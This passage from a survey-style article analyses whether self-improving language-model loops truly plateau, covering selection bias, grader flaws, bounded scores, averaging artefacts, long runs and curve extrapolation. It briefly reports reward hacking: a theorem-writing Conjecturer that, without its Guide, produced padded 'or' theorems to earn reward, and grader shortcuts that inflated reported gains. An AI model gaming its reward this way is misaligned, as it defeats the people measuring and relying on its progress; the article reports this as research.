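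Hu and Tang tested the effect in loops where a small Qwen model rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions, and the loop keeps the best one if it beats the current instructions on a fixed set of selection questions. They then scored the resulting instructions on 600 questions the loop had never used. With 16 selection questions, the loop's own final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

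On Banking77, a set of customer queries to sort into categories, the loops with 16 selection questions had an average reported gain of 12.5 points, but their scores on the unused questions fell by 0.6 points. The same small model did improve on TREC, a question-classification task, by 13.7 points with 16 selection questions and 24.2 with 256.

Selection can also contribute to a false plateau. Once luck inflates one version's score, later versions must beat that score, and the loop may reject real improvements that don't. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. They found signs of it but could not isolate its effect, and few of their later candidates were real improvements.

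The artefact also appears on harder tasks. Zeng and colleagues took 16 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and rescored every intermediate version eight times per task. The loops had recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but after rescoring the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

In another experiment, they compared the best of many candidates with the best result expected from luck if all the candidates were equally good. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 100, the best success rate per task rose from 49.2% to 61.8%. Luck would explain all but about 3.4 of those 12.6 points. The remaining gain was real, so better versions did exist, but the loops were failing to identify them.

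The remedy is to score the chosen version on fresh questions that played no part in choosing it. Hu and Tang tested both the original and the current instructions on 64 fresh questions. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a 16-question loop uses to test candidates, and it removed the average bias. Individual estimates were still off by about 5.7 points, so measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred fresh questions. The questions stop being fresh once the loop uses them to choose the next version.

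Fresh questions don't help if the grader is at fault. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains earlier studies had reported on twelve benchmarks. In many cases, one added sentence recovered most of the gain, such as one telling the model to use the only answer format the grader accepted. When they repaired the graders and rescored the same instructions, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Their study covers agents whose underlying models stay fixed, so it doesn't establish how common such shortcuts are in loops that train the model.

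### Scores with a maximum

A percentage score can't keep growing logarithmically forever, because it can't exceed 100%. The practical maximum is often lower, since some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key. A plateau near that maximum may be caused by the test, even if the model is still improving.

Hu and Tang tested GEPA, a program that improves instructions by studying a model's failures, on GSM8K. It produced no real gain, but the model already answered 95% of the questions correctly. The loop may have been unable to improve the instructions further, or the test may have had too little room left to show an improvement.

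Suppose a system starts with even odds of success, and its odds double every round. Its log-odds (the logarithm of successes divided by failures) would rise by the same amount each time, but its accuracy would be 50%, 66.7%, 80%, 88.9%, 94.1%, 97.0% and 98.5%. These scores look like typical saturation, and the last gain would be hard to detect with 500 questions.

Relative ratings use a scale of this kind. In the Elo system, a player who leads an opponent by d points is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and doubling the odds adds about 120 points. Ratings have no upper limit, provided that some opponents are strong enough to win some of the games.

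Ratings have drawbacks too. A system can learn to beat its own earlier versions without getting better at anything else. Wang also notes that a rating combines the results of many pairings into one number, and a single error bar may not suit every comparison between two models.

Another option is to measure the length of problem that the system solves half the time. Assume that a problem consists of steps, that the system has the same probability of getting each step right, and that one mistake ruins the result. At 90% reliability per step, the system solves problems of about 7 steps half the time. At 99% the length is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. The last improvement adds less than one percentage point of accuracy per step but multiplies the length by ten. Real problems rarely split into equal and independent steps, and the measure works only while the test contains problems long enough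 that the system fails them.

A scale that spreads out scores near the maximum can reveal late growth that a percentage compresses. It can also make small changes there look large, so a straight line on such a scale is not evidence that growth will continue. Changing the scale can't reveal growth in a score that stays at exactly 55% for several rounds, because that score will be flat on any scale calculated from it.

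### Changing what the loop measures at a plateau

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a loop that responds to a plateau by changing what it measures. An AI agent tries to raise a language model's score on one benchmark, called the anchor. In each iteration, the agent studies the model's failures, prepares extra training data, retrains the model from its base version and tests it on the anchor.

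In the fixed version of the loop, the agent relies on the anchor's overall score. In the adaptive version, when the agent reaches a plateau, it first breaks down the existing results by type of failure. If that stops helping, it adds harder questions, and later it adds related benchmarks. The researchers ran both versions on eight anchors, four for reading long texts and four for following instructions. The best scores averaged 66.4 for the fixed version and 73.7 for the adaptive one.

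One fixed run used LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long texts. Its scores over seven iterations were 53.4, 54.1, 54.5, 54.7, 54.9, 55.0 and 55.0. The whole rise is smaller than the 2.2-point standard error for a test of this size, although using the same questions every time and averaging four answers to each makes the comparison more precise than that. A breakdown by length of text showed where the remaining failures were:

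| Length of text | Share of the test | Score at the plateau | Score after the breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 32,000 tokens | 35% | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| 32,000 to 128,000 tokens | 40% | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Over 128,000 tokens | 25% | 36.8 | 39.4 |
| Whole test | 100% | 55.0 | 55.7 |

Only 3% of the training data came from the longest group, so the agent added more long texts, and the score began to rise again. But the longest group contains only about 126 questions, and a gain of 2.6 points is about three questions. This gain alone is weak evidence that the plateau had ended.

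A stronger case is MRCR v2, a 2,167-question test of finding earlier passages in long conversations. The breakdown showed that 31% of the answers exceeded the length limit, which the agent traced to training examples that lacked written reasoning. After it added the reasoning, the share of overlong answers fell to 8% and the score rose from 87.2 to 90.3, a gain of about four times the standard error for a test of that size. The model had evidently been capable of more than its plateau suggested.

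The adaptive loop's reported gains are all measured on the unchanged anchor, so it never compares scores from different sets of questions and does not move the target in the usual sense. It is a different procedure from the fixed loop because different information guides the next round of training. The fixed loop may have saturated at 55.0, but the adaptive result shows that the limit came from that procedure, not from the model or the test.

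The size of the improvement is less certain. The anchor scores guided the choice of training data, and the researchers report the best version from each run, so the best-so-far artefact affects both loops. Their error bars, of around half a point, come from rescoring the same models and leave out the variation between repeated runs. However, the adaptive loop did better on all eight anchors, which would happen by chance once in 256 times if the two loops were equally good. It also led by 8.4 points on MRCR v2 and by 3.9 on LIFBench, which has 2,802 items. Luck in the choice of questions has little effect on tests of that size.

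The paper says the adaptive loop "reaches a higher asymptote on every benchmark", but the evidence supports only a higher score. To estimate an asymptote, the researchers would have to run the adaptive loop until it too levelled off, or fit a curve and test its forecast.

### Averages of tasks that improve at different speeds

In the LongBench run, the overall score hid a group of questions with much more room for improvement. Averaging can also change the shape of a growth curve, as psychologists found when they studied human practice. For decades, many of them held that people get faster at a task according to a power law. In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort looked at individuals instead of group averages and found that an exponential curve fit most of them better. *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) likewise treats the power law as an artefact of averaging.

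The same thing can happen with two tasks. Suppose a system starts at 20% on both and could eventually reach 80% on both. On task A, each round closes 55% of the remaining distance, and on task B only 5%. Both curves are bounded exponentials:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 20.0 | 53.0 | 67.9 | 74.5 | 77.5 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
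| Task B | 20.0 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 28.6 | 31.1 | 33.6 | 35.9 | 44.1 | 58.5 |
| Average | 20.0 | 38.0 | 46.9 | 51.5 | 54.3 | 56.2 | 57.7 | 62.0 | 69.2 |
| Power law, 80 − 60/(1 + t)^0.52 | 20.0 | 38.2 | 46.1 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 56.4 | 58.2 | 62.8 | 67.7 |

For the first six rounds, the average stays within 0.8 points of the power law, although neither task follows one. Nearly all of the early growth comes from task A. Once task A is close to its ceiling, the slow growth of task B remains, and the average appears to slow gradually, as a power law does.

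Fitting a curve to the average can also give a ceiling that is far too low. A bounded exponential fitted to the averages from rounds 0 to 6 matches them to within about 0.6 points and gives a ceiling of 58, but the average passes 58 in round 7 and continues toward 80. Fitting the two tasks separately would give the right ceiling, at least with scores this exact.

With more tasks, an average score can even look as if it will grow without limit. If a system learns 10 new tasks from a 100-task benchmark every time the number of rounds doubles, its score rises by 10 points per doubling, exactly as under a logarithmic law. The growth stops once the system has learned all 100 tasks, and the earlier scores give no sign that it will.

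This is a reason for caution with any average over different tests, including SCOPE's average over eight. Researchers can check for the artefact by publishing the scores on each test and fitting a curve to each, but each test has fewer questions, so the separate curves are noisier. A single test may also mix easy and hard questions that improve at different speeds. A plain exponential may not fit each part either. In most of the types of experiment analysed in *Refining the Law of Practice*, a delayed exponential fitted best, with improvement starting slowly before it follows the usual curve. A loop with such a delay could look flat in its first few rounds with most of its growth still to come.

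## Runs extended to many rounds

The most direct way to find out whether a flattening score will keep rising is to run the loop longer. This takes a lot of compute, so few researchers have done it. The longest runs in this section lasted about 200 rounds on theorem proving, about 100 rounds on copying strings of digits, and 614 GPU-hours on physics problems. Some were still improving at the end, some had been flat for most of their length, and others had broken down.

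### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

Bailey and colleagues' loop, called Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), has a Conjecturer, a Solver and a Guide. All three roles start as copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The targets are 3,323 theorems, from school to undergraduate level. The researchers first removed theorems that other proving models could solve easily or that a language model judged unprovable.

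Each round works as follows:

1. For every target that is still unproved, the Conjecturer writes one related theorem that should be easier.
2. The Solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each new theorem. It gives up to 5 points for relevance to the target, up to 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no redundant assumptions. A very complicated conclusion reduces the whole score to zero.
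4. The Solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it solved in no more than half of its attempts.
5. The Conjecturer trains on a reward that multiplies the Guide's score by a difficulty score. The difficulty score is one minus the Solver's success rate, but it is zero for theorems that the Solver never proved and for the easiest 30%.

The main measure is the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets that the loop has proved at least once. It can never fall, and it can rise even when the Solver isn't improving, because each round gives it eight more chances to prove each target. Unlike a best-so-far score on a noisy test, it counts only proofs that Lean has checked.

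Two other results suggest that the Solver did improve. SGS proved more targets than the original model did through repeated attempts alone. The share of targets that the current Solver could prove within eight attempts also rose steadily.

The more demanding comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), in which the Solver trains on the targets without a Conjecturer or a Guide. Bailey and colleagues tuned three RL algorithms and used the best as the baseline. After 4 million attempts, the baseline had proved 59.5% of the targets, leaving 1,346 unproved. SGS was ahead throughout. By the end of its run, at about 8 million attempts, it had proved almost 10% of those 1,346.

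That last figure somewhat overstates SGS's advantage. The baseline scores zero on those targets by definition, it made half as many attempts, and a second baseline run would probably have proved a few of them. Bailey and colleagues also report that SGS overtook a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover, but the larger model had only four attempts at each target, while SGS had made more than a thousand by that point.

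A short run would have ranked some methods differently. When Bailey and colleagues compared SGS with STP, an earlier self-play method for Lean, SGS took the lead only after about 1 million attempts, or roughly 25 rounds.

### The ceiling fitted to the 200-round run

Bailey and colleagues fitted a log-sigmoid curve to the cumulative solve rate. The fitted ceiling for SGS was 67.1%, which they describe as 7% above the baseline's ceiling. SGS passed the baseline's fitted ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, so part of this advantage was measured.

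SGS's final solve rate was at most 63.6%, the rate it would reach by proving every target that the baseline did and a tenth of the other 1,346. The run therefore ended at least 3.5 points below its fitted ceiling, and the rest of the rise to that ceiling is extrapolation.

To test the fit, they removed the last 30% of the data, and the fitted ceiling fell by 1.6%. They also fitted the curve 100 times, each time to a random half of the points, and the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%. They advise caution about differences between methods that are smaller than this.

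Both checks are less demanding than they sound. A random half of the points still covers the whole run, so fitting the curve to that half doesn't test extrapolation. Removing the last 30% does, but only over about half a doubling of attempts, while the fitted data span more than six doublings, from 100,000 to 8 million attempts. The fitted ceiling was also higher with the full data than with the shortened data, so it might have risen again if the run had continued.

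Neither check tests whether a ceiling exists, because a log-sigmoid curve always has one. The checks also reuse points from a single run, so they don't measure variation between repeated runs. Bailey and colleagues say that the true ceilings are unknown and that fitted curves are "not a substitute for real long-running performance".

They also left the first 100,000 attempts out of the fit, because the rapid early gains did not represent the later trend. A round of SGS takes between about 27,000 and 53,000 attempts, depending on how many new theorems the Conjecturer writes, so this excluded the first two to four rounds, and many published runs are no longer than that.

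### Addition from 10 digits to 100

The clearest case of long growth without a plateau comes from *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025), which trained small models on the much simpler tasks of adding numbers, copying strings and finding paths through mazes. Most of the models had 14 million parameters and were trained from scratch.

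In the main addition experiment, the model first learned from 2 million correct sums with numbers of up to 16 digits. The digits were in reverse order so that the model could work from the units upwards and carry as it went. In each round, the model answered 50,000 sums one digit longer than before, then trained on its own unchecked answers together with the earlier data.

The training data grew by one digit per round and reached 100 digits in round 84, and the model was still almost perfect at that length. Lee and colleagues say their addition results extended from 10 digits to 100 "without apparent saturation". In a similar experiment, a model that had learned to copy strings of up to 10 digits could copy strings of more than 120 after about 100 rounds.

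The choice of score matters here because the length of the longest sum has no maximum. If the score had been accuracy on 20-digit sums, it would have reached nearly 100% early in the run, and the same model would have appeared to saturate.

The researchers scheduled an increase of one digit per round, so the straight line on a chart of length against rounds doesn't show how fast the model's ability grew. That ability grew faster than the schedule. The number of digits the model could handle beyond its training data, at 99% accuracy or better, increased roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

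Lee and colleagues therefore tried adding several lengths at once, and the models reached long sums in fewer rounds. But they chose the lengths using the model's accuracy on test questions with known answers. A loop without correct answers for harder problems would need another way to decide how quickly to increase the difficulty.

This is good evidence that a self-improvement loop doesn't have to stall within a few rounds, but weaker evidence about loops for software engineering or research. The rule for adding two digits and a carry is the same in a 100-digit sum as in a 10-digit one, so a model that has learned the rule mainly needs to apply it reliably for longer. The researchers also supplied every new sum and knew exactly how hard it was, and few other tasks have such a simple measure of difficulty.

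### Runs that failed as they went on

The same method failed on several harder tasks. When the digits were in the usual order, the model's performance started to decline after a few rounds. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. Wrong answers enter the training data, the next model makes more mistakes on slightly longer problems, and those mistakes become training data too.

A slow decline could go unnoticed in a short run. If, for example, each round's answers were 1% less accurate than the last round's, accuracy would fall from 100% to 97% after three rounds, a drop easy to dismiss as noise. It would reach 90% after ten rounds and 55% after sixty.

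The real process can be more abrupt. Lee and colleagues added wrong answers to the training data of the reverse-addition model and ran five more rounds. The model tolerated errors up to a certain level, beyond which its accuracy on longer sums collapsed. That level was higher in round 20 than in round 5. A curve fitted to the earlier scores would not predict this collapse or the sudden falls in two of the SCOPE variants.

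Simple filters prevented several of the failures:

| Task | Without a filter | Filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in the usual order | Deteriorated within 10 rounds | Discard answers much shorter than the longest ones | Above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits in a 60-round run |
| Multiplication | 13.7% correct on six-digit numbers after 7 rounds | Discard short answers, and keep those on which at least four of five models agree | Almost perfect up to nine-digit numbers by round 31 |
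| Mazes with longer paths | Collapsed as errors built up | Keep answers on which three models agree | Paths of up to 30 steps, from a start of 9 |

None of these filters uses the correct answers. Filtering by agreement between models requires training several models, so those runs also used more compute than the unfiltered ones.

In SGS, the failure came much later. Bailey and colleagues ran a version without the Guide, which rewarded the Conjecturer only for how hard its theorems were for the Solver. At about 4 million attempts, around round 100, the Conjecturer began to produce many more theorems that the Solver could prove, but most were useless. Their conclusions became nearly ten times as long as those of the targets, and the share consisting of alternatives joined by "or" rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets.

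A theorem of the form "A or B or C" can look complicated and still be provable, because it is true if any one of its parts is true. With such theorems, the Conjecturer had found a way to earn its reward without helping the Solver prove the targets. A run of 3 rounds, or even 50, would have ended before this happened.

Without the Guide, the quality of the theorems collapsed, but the Solver's score did not. It stayed well above the RL baseline, with a fitted ceiling of 65.5%, compared with 67.1% for full SGS. That 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the range within which Bailey and colleagues advise caution. The collapse in theorem quality is better evidence for the Guide, and a chart of the solve rate alone would not have shown it.

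Before the main experiment, Bailey and colleagues carried out a long test run, looked for flaws in the generated theorems and wrote the Guide's scoring instructions to penalize them. The full version then ran for 200 rounds without this kind of degeneration. A different failure could still appear later, especially since the Guide stays fixed while the other two models change. Bailey and colleagues expect harder problems to require a Guide that learns.

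A third kind of failure starts with the Solver. Bailey and colleagues replaced its training method with CISPO, a widely used RL algorithm. The Solver's attempts at each theorem soon became nearly identical, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The Conjecturer gets no reward for either kind of theorem, so it had almost nothing to learn from. The loop's fitted ceiling was essentially the same as that of CISPO alone.

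### Flat and declining late phases

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StudyBench*, measured run length in GPU-hours instead of rounds. Their benchmark tests how much a model can learn from 11 physics textbooks. They followed five loops, all starting from the language model Qwen3-8B:

- ACE collects formulas, strategies and common mistakes in a set of notes that the model can consult.
- GEPA, which Hu and Tang also tested, rewrites the model's instructions.
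- Intuitor trains the model with its own confidence as the reward.
- R-Zero has one copy of the model write problems for another copy to solve.
- Bonito turns textbook passages into questions and answers, and trains the model on them.

The test had 109 questions from the textbooks' harder exercises, which the researchers had removed from the training material. A question counted as solved if the model answered it correctly in at least one of eight attempts. The original model scored 29.4%.

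| Loop | Length of run (GPU-hours) | Highest level | Reached after (GPU-hours) | Late phase | Doublings of compute after that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 62.5 | about 40% | 8.5 | Average between 38% and 41% | 2.9 |
| GEPA | 112.5 | 44.3% | 30.5 | Flat at 44.3% | 1.9 |
| Intuitor | 106.3 | about 42% | 75.3 | Fell to 38.2% | 0.5 |
| R-Zero | 614 | about 42% | 495 | Fell to 39.1% | 0.3 |
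| Bonito | 8.1 | about 30% | – | Varied around the starting score, ended at 28.1% | – |

Chen and colleagues conclude that all five loops saturated well before using up their compute, and that further progress will require "a different self-evolution loop, not a longer one". The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, suggests that this conclusion is much better supported for ACE and GEPA than for the other three.

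The evidence is strongest for ACE because Chen and colleagues ran it with three random seeds. All three runs improved sharply at first, then stopped improving with more than 85% of the compute still to be used. If the score had kept rising by 1 point per doubling of compute, it would have gained about 3 points over the rest of the run. The average stayed within a band about 3 points wide, so growth at that pace should have been just visible.

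R-Zero is a much weaker case. It reached its highest score after 495 of its 614 GPU-hours, which left little time to observe a plateau. Its score then fell by about 3 points, or three questions. When Chen and colleagues tested the final R-Zero model three times, the scores had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so the fall may be chance variation. Intuitor's decline of about 4 points is also uncertain, because its final score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

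Bonito provides little evidence about long runs because Chen and colleagues added only one self-improvement round to the original method. The score never rose clearly above its starting level, so there was no clear growth that could level off.

GEPA's score stayed at 44.3% for 82 GPU-hours. The lock-in effect that Hu and Tang described may explain this, since the program chose between versions on a validation set of just 32 questions, where the standard error of a score is almost 9 points. A larger validation set might therefore raise the plateau without any change to the model or the training material.

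A separate experiment supports the view that the loops, rather than the model, were the limiting factor. Chen and colleagues gave the trained models hints based on the textbooks for 90 olympiad problems. With hints, the models from ACE, GEPA, Intuitor and R-Zero each solved about 90% of the problems, compared with 3% to 7% without.

The 90% figure is high partly because the researchers kept only problems that the original model could solve with these same hints, which another language model had written after seeing the answers. With hints from a different language model, the original model solved 62% of the problems, still far more than any of the loops achieved without hints. The model could use the knowledge in the textbooks when given hints, but none of the loops taught it to do so on its own.

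### Plateaus and the supply of tasks

If a loop levels off because it has run out of useful tasks, giving it more tasks should raise the plateau. *SWE-growth* tested this for agents that repair software. In its loop, one model inserts bugs into working programs. A Student model and a stronger, unchanging Teacher model then each try four times to repair each program. If the Student always fails and the Teacher succeeds at least twice, the Student learns from the Teacher's repairs. If the Student succeeds at least once but less often than the Teacher, it trains on the task with reinforcement learning.

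The researchers first used 101 real software issues as the source of these bugs, then repeated the experiment with 400 and 1,000. Each run continued until its score on the development set levelled off. With more source issues, scores on SWE-bench Pro, a test of 731 repair tasks, kept rising for more rounds and reached a higher level. Results on TerminalBench, which tests work in a command-line terminal, did not follow this pattern.

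| Source tasks | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| 400 | 32.6% | 17.7% |
| 1,000 | 33.3% | 16.1% |

The increase on SWE-bench Pro fits the idea that a shortage of tasks limited the smaller runs, but it is small. Ten times as many tasks added 1.3 points, or about 0.4 points per doubling. In the paper's main experiment, repeated evaluations of the same model had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.3 points. With three evaluations per model, the difference between two averages therefore has a standard error of about 1 point, before allowing for variation between training runs. The fall of 1.6 points on TerminalBench is similarly uncertain, because scores there varied by about 2 points.

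Adding rounds made even less difference than adding tasks. In the main experiment with 101 source tasks, the Student rose from 27.7% to 31.7% by Round 2, and the longer run with the same number of tasks reached 32.0%. Nearly all of the gain came early, and the plateau with 101 tasks looks real at the precision of this test.

The Teacher may also limit the loop. A task is useful only if the Teacher does better on it than the Student, so useful tasks would run out if the Student caught up on the kinds of bugs the loop generates. But the Teacher's overall score doesn't seem to determine how well the Student does. With a Teacher that scored 51.2% on SWE-bench Pro instead of 38.5%, the Student reached 31.1% after Round 2, slightly less than the 31.7% it reached with the original Teacher.

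SGS offers clearer evidence that a loop can run short of useful tasks, because Bailey and colleagues counted them. In one version, they never trained the Conjecturer, so it kept writing the same kinds of theorems. The Solver soon mastered these, and each round produced fewer theorems that could still teach it something. As that number shrinks, the loop turns into ordinary RL on the targets. This version did better than the RL baseline but worse than full SGS. From the solve rate alone, the researchers could have seen that growth was slowing but not why.

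### Questions that remain after a long run

The runs fall into different groups, and similar late scores can have different causes:

| Run | Late phase | Effect of changing an input |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse addition, more than 80 rounds | No plateau | A faster schedule reached long sums in fewer rounds |
| SGS, about 200 rounds | Slow growth | Removing the Guide led to useless theorems after about 100 rounds |
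| SGS with an untrained Conjecturer | Fewer and fewer useful theorems | Training the Conjecturer raised the solve rate |
| ACE, 62.5 GPU-hours | Flat in three repeats | Not tested |
| GEPA, 112.5 GPU-hours | Flat in one run | Not tested |
| *SWE-growth*, until scores levelled off | Plateau near 32% | Ten times as many tasks added 1.3 points, close to the noise |
| Addition in the usual order | Collapse | A filter allowed 60 rounds with high accuracy |

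ACE's plateau is the most firmly established of these, but no one tested whether changing an input would raise or lower it. For example, its notes were limited to 12,000 tokens, and Chen and colleagues deleted the least useful entries to stay within that limit. A higher limit might or might not have allowed further gains.

Even a very long run can't rule out every form of slow growth. Of the curves fitted earlier to the six-round SCOPE run, the logarithmic curve predicts a score of 57.9 at round 200 and the bounded exponential predicts 45.9, so a run of that length would easily separate them. But the power law with a ceiling of about 80, which fitted the first six rounds nearly as well, predicts 54.8. That is only about 3 points below the logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling, and a power law with a higher ceiling could be closer still.

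A flat phase has the opposite problem, because growth may continue too slowly to see. ACE could have been gaining half a point per doubling of compute, which would have added only about 1.4 points during its flat phase. At that rate, another 3 points would take six more doublings, or about 4,000 GPU-hours. The data can't exclude such growth, but they show that running ACE longer would be a poor use of compute.

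A long run also does not replace repeated runs. The results of repeated runs can diverge over time, so the late part of the single 200-round SGS run may reflect that particular run more than the loop's general behavior.

We can't tell from the late scores alone why a loop has stopped improving. Software translated the SGS targets into Lean from ordinary mathematical language, and translation mistakes can turn a true theorem into a false one. The researchers removed the targets that a language model labelled unsolvable but kept the uncertain cases. Some targets that SGS never proved may therefore have no proof, in which case part of the gap between its fitted ceiling and 100% is due to flaws in the problem set. To find out how much, someone would have to examine the unproved theorems individually, for instance by trying to prove their negations.

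## Fitting the early part of a run and predicting the rest

When several curves fit all the scores from a run, researchers can still use an extrapolation test to compare the curves. They fit each curve to only the early part of the run, forecast the later part and check the forecasts against the measured scores.

The most informative tests come from two studies of language models and a decades-long experiment with bacteria. Both language-model studies use reinforcement learning on fixed sets of problems. The models do not write new problems or change their own training procedure, so these are not self-improvement loops in the sense used here. These studies show how well the forecasting method works but do not measure how such loops grow.

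### The extrapolation test step by step

1. Choose a cutoff before looking at the later scores.
2. Fit at least two curves to the scores up to the cutoff, one with a ceiling and one without.
3. Write down each curve's forecast for the later rounds.
4. Continue the run under the same procedure, or uncover the scores held back.
5. Compare the forecast errors with each other and with the noise in the scores.

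The test can distinguish between curves that fit the early data equally well because their forecasts diverge in later rounds. The four invented curves in the first section were nearly identical through round 4 but up to 4.4 points apart by round 10. The test also does not need a penalty for extra constants, like the one in AICc, because fitting noise in the early scores does not help a curve forecast later ones.

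Kwan and colleagues' six-round SCOPE run is long enough for a small example. The cutoff is round 3, where their main experiment ended. The table gives forecasts from two fitting windows, one with the starting score (round 0) and one without it. The logarithmic curve uses ln(1 + t) in the first window and ln(t) in the second.

| Round | Measured score | Logarithmic, rounds 0–3 | Bounded exponential, rounds 0–3 | Logarithmic, rounds 1–3 | Bounded exponential, rounds 1–3 |
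|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43.9 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.0 | 43.8 |
| 5 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 45.4 | 44.7 | 44.1 |
| 6 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 44.3 |
| Ceiling | – | none | 49.7 | none | 44.5 |

With the first window, the bounded exponential fits the early scores better than the logarithmic curve, with a root-mean-square error of 0.14 points against 0.29. On the later rounds, the logarithmic curve is more accurate, with an error of 0.2 points against 1.0. The bounded exponential predicts those rounds only slightly better than assuming the score stays at 43.1, which gives an error of 1.3 points.

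The bounded curve forecast worse than the logarithmic curve because it predicted too much growth. The model happened to gain more in round 2 than in round 1, and a curve with three constants fitted to four scores could follow that increase, which raised its ceiling to 49.7. The logarithmic curve's better forecast is therefore not evidence that the model has no ceiling.

Leaving out the starting score changes the result again. Both curves now miss by about 0.3 points, in opposite directions. The bounded curve's ceiling falls to 44.5, which the model passed in round 6. Changing the fitting window by one score therefore moved the estimated ceiling by more than 5 points and eliminated one curve's clear lead over the other.

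### ScaleRL: from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. Their training recipe, ScaleRL, rewards a language model for correct answers to a set of about 53,000 maths questions, which the model goes through many times. Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured its success rate on 1,000 questions kept out of training, using 16 answers per question.

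Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted a log-sigmoid curve to the scores from the first 50,000 hours and extended it over the rest, and the later scores followed the forecast closely. The fitted asymptote was 0.645, and the researchers estimated that the run flattened near 0.65.

For comparison, they also fitted a power law with a ceiling. The estimates depend heavily on which part of the run the fit includes:

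| Part of the run used (GPU-hours) | Asymptote, log-sigmoid | Asymptote, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50,000 | 0.645 | – |
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 0.74 |
| 30,000 to 60,000 | – | close to the observed level |
| 0 to 100,000 | 0.655 | – |

Fitted to two windows that share more than 90% of their compute, the power law gave a ceiling of 100% for one and 74% for the other, while the log-sigmoid curve gave the same ceiling for both. The results differ because the two formulas diverge in the early part of the run. An S-shaped curve can fit a slow start followed by a steep climb, but a power law has to change its whole shape to fit those early scores, which distorts its estimate of the ceiling.

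Khatri and colleagues normally leave the first 1,500 GPU-hours, or about one pass through the questions, out of the fit because the score rises quickly and almost in a straight line then. They chose this cutoff from experience, since a later start left too few points and an earlier one often added noise. For this run the cutoff made little difference to the log-sigmoid fit, but they could only establish that by trying several windows.

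Such checks need far more data than most self-improvement runs provide. Khatri and colleagues count about 75 evaluation points for this run and consider that few. Those points would cover all 7,400 steps, so the fit to the first half probably used fewer. The extended SCOPE run has seven evaluation points.

The researchers trained three independent copies of a smaller ScaleRL run to measure how much the asymptote varies by chance. The fitted asymptotes varied by at most 0.015 either way, so the researchers treat differences of less than 0.02 between methods as too small to interpret. Three repeats give only a rough idea of the variation, and the 100,000-hour experiment itself, which used a larger batch of answers per step, was run only once.

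They repeated the test in other settings, fitting the first 8,000 GPU-hours of several runs and forecasting up to 16,000. For a much larger model, Scout, they fitted the first 16,000 and forecast up to 45,000, nearly three times the compute used in the fit. The later scores again followed the fitted curves.

The forecasts worked only for recipes that remained stable. A recipe based on GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many of the model's answers ran past the length limit. At the standard batch size, training typically broke down once 10% to 15% of answers were cut off, so tracking that share gave some warning. A forecast is therefore more credible if researchers also track the quantities that tend to change before a run fails.

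### The ceiling built into the log-sigmoid curve

Like the fitted ceiling for SGS, the ScaleRL asymptote can't by itself show that a ceiling exists, because the log-sigmoid formula always includes one. Khatri and colleagues also tried the power law, but it has a ceiling too. They did not report a fit of the log-linear law or any other unbounded curve. They also searched for the asymptote only between 0.450 and 0.800, so they could not have found a higher value.

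The run itself offers some evidence that growth was slowing. The reported constants imply that the gain per doubling of compute had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 50,000 GPU-hours, whereas under a log-linear law it would have stayed the same. A log-linear law would therefore have been hard to fit to the scores from the whole first half.

The second half of the run provides less evidence than its length suggests. According to the fitted curve, the model had already made 93% of its total possible gain by the cutoff and would reach 98% by the end, so the forecast covered a rise of at most 3 percentage points. If the score had kept growing at its 50,000-hour rate per doubling of GPU-hours, it would have finished at most 2 points above the forecast. The test shows that the log-sigmoid curve describes the run well up to 100,000 GPU-hours, but it doesn't rule out slow growth after that.

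Khatri and colleagues' data don't fully support their claim that the power law's asymptote of 1.0 is "clearly incorrect". A score of 0.65 after 100,000 GPU-hours makes a ceiling of 1.0 implausible but doesn't rule it out, because a power law can approach its ceiling very slowly. Comparing the two curves' forecast errors on the second half of the run would have provided stronger evidence.

Even a correct asymptote applies only to the training procedure used in that run. In smaller ScaleRL runs, the fitted asymptote was 0.610 when the model could write up to about 14,000 tokens per answer, and 0.645 when it could write up to 32,000. The longer limit slowed early progress, so a short comparison would have favoured the shorter limit, even though its asymptote was lower.

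### Two runs with different late phases

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a bounded law with an unbounded one. They trained the language model Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 maths problems in one run, and on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems in another. They fitted both laws to the scores up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

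Their log-linear law is

R = R0 + B_lin ln(C/C_ref)

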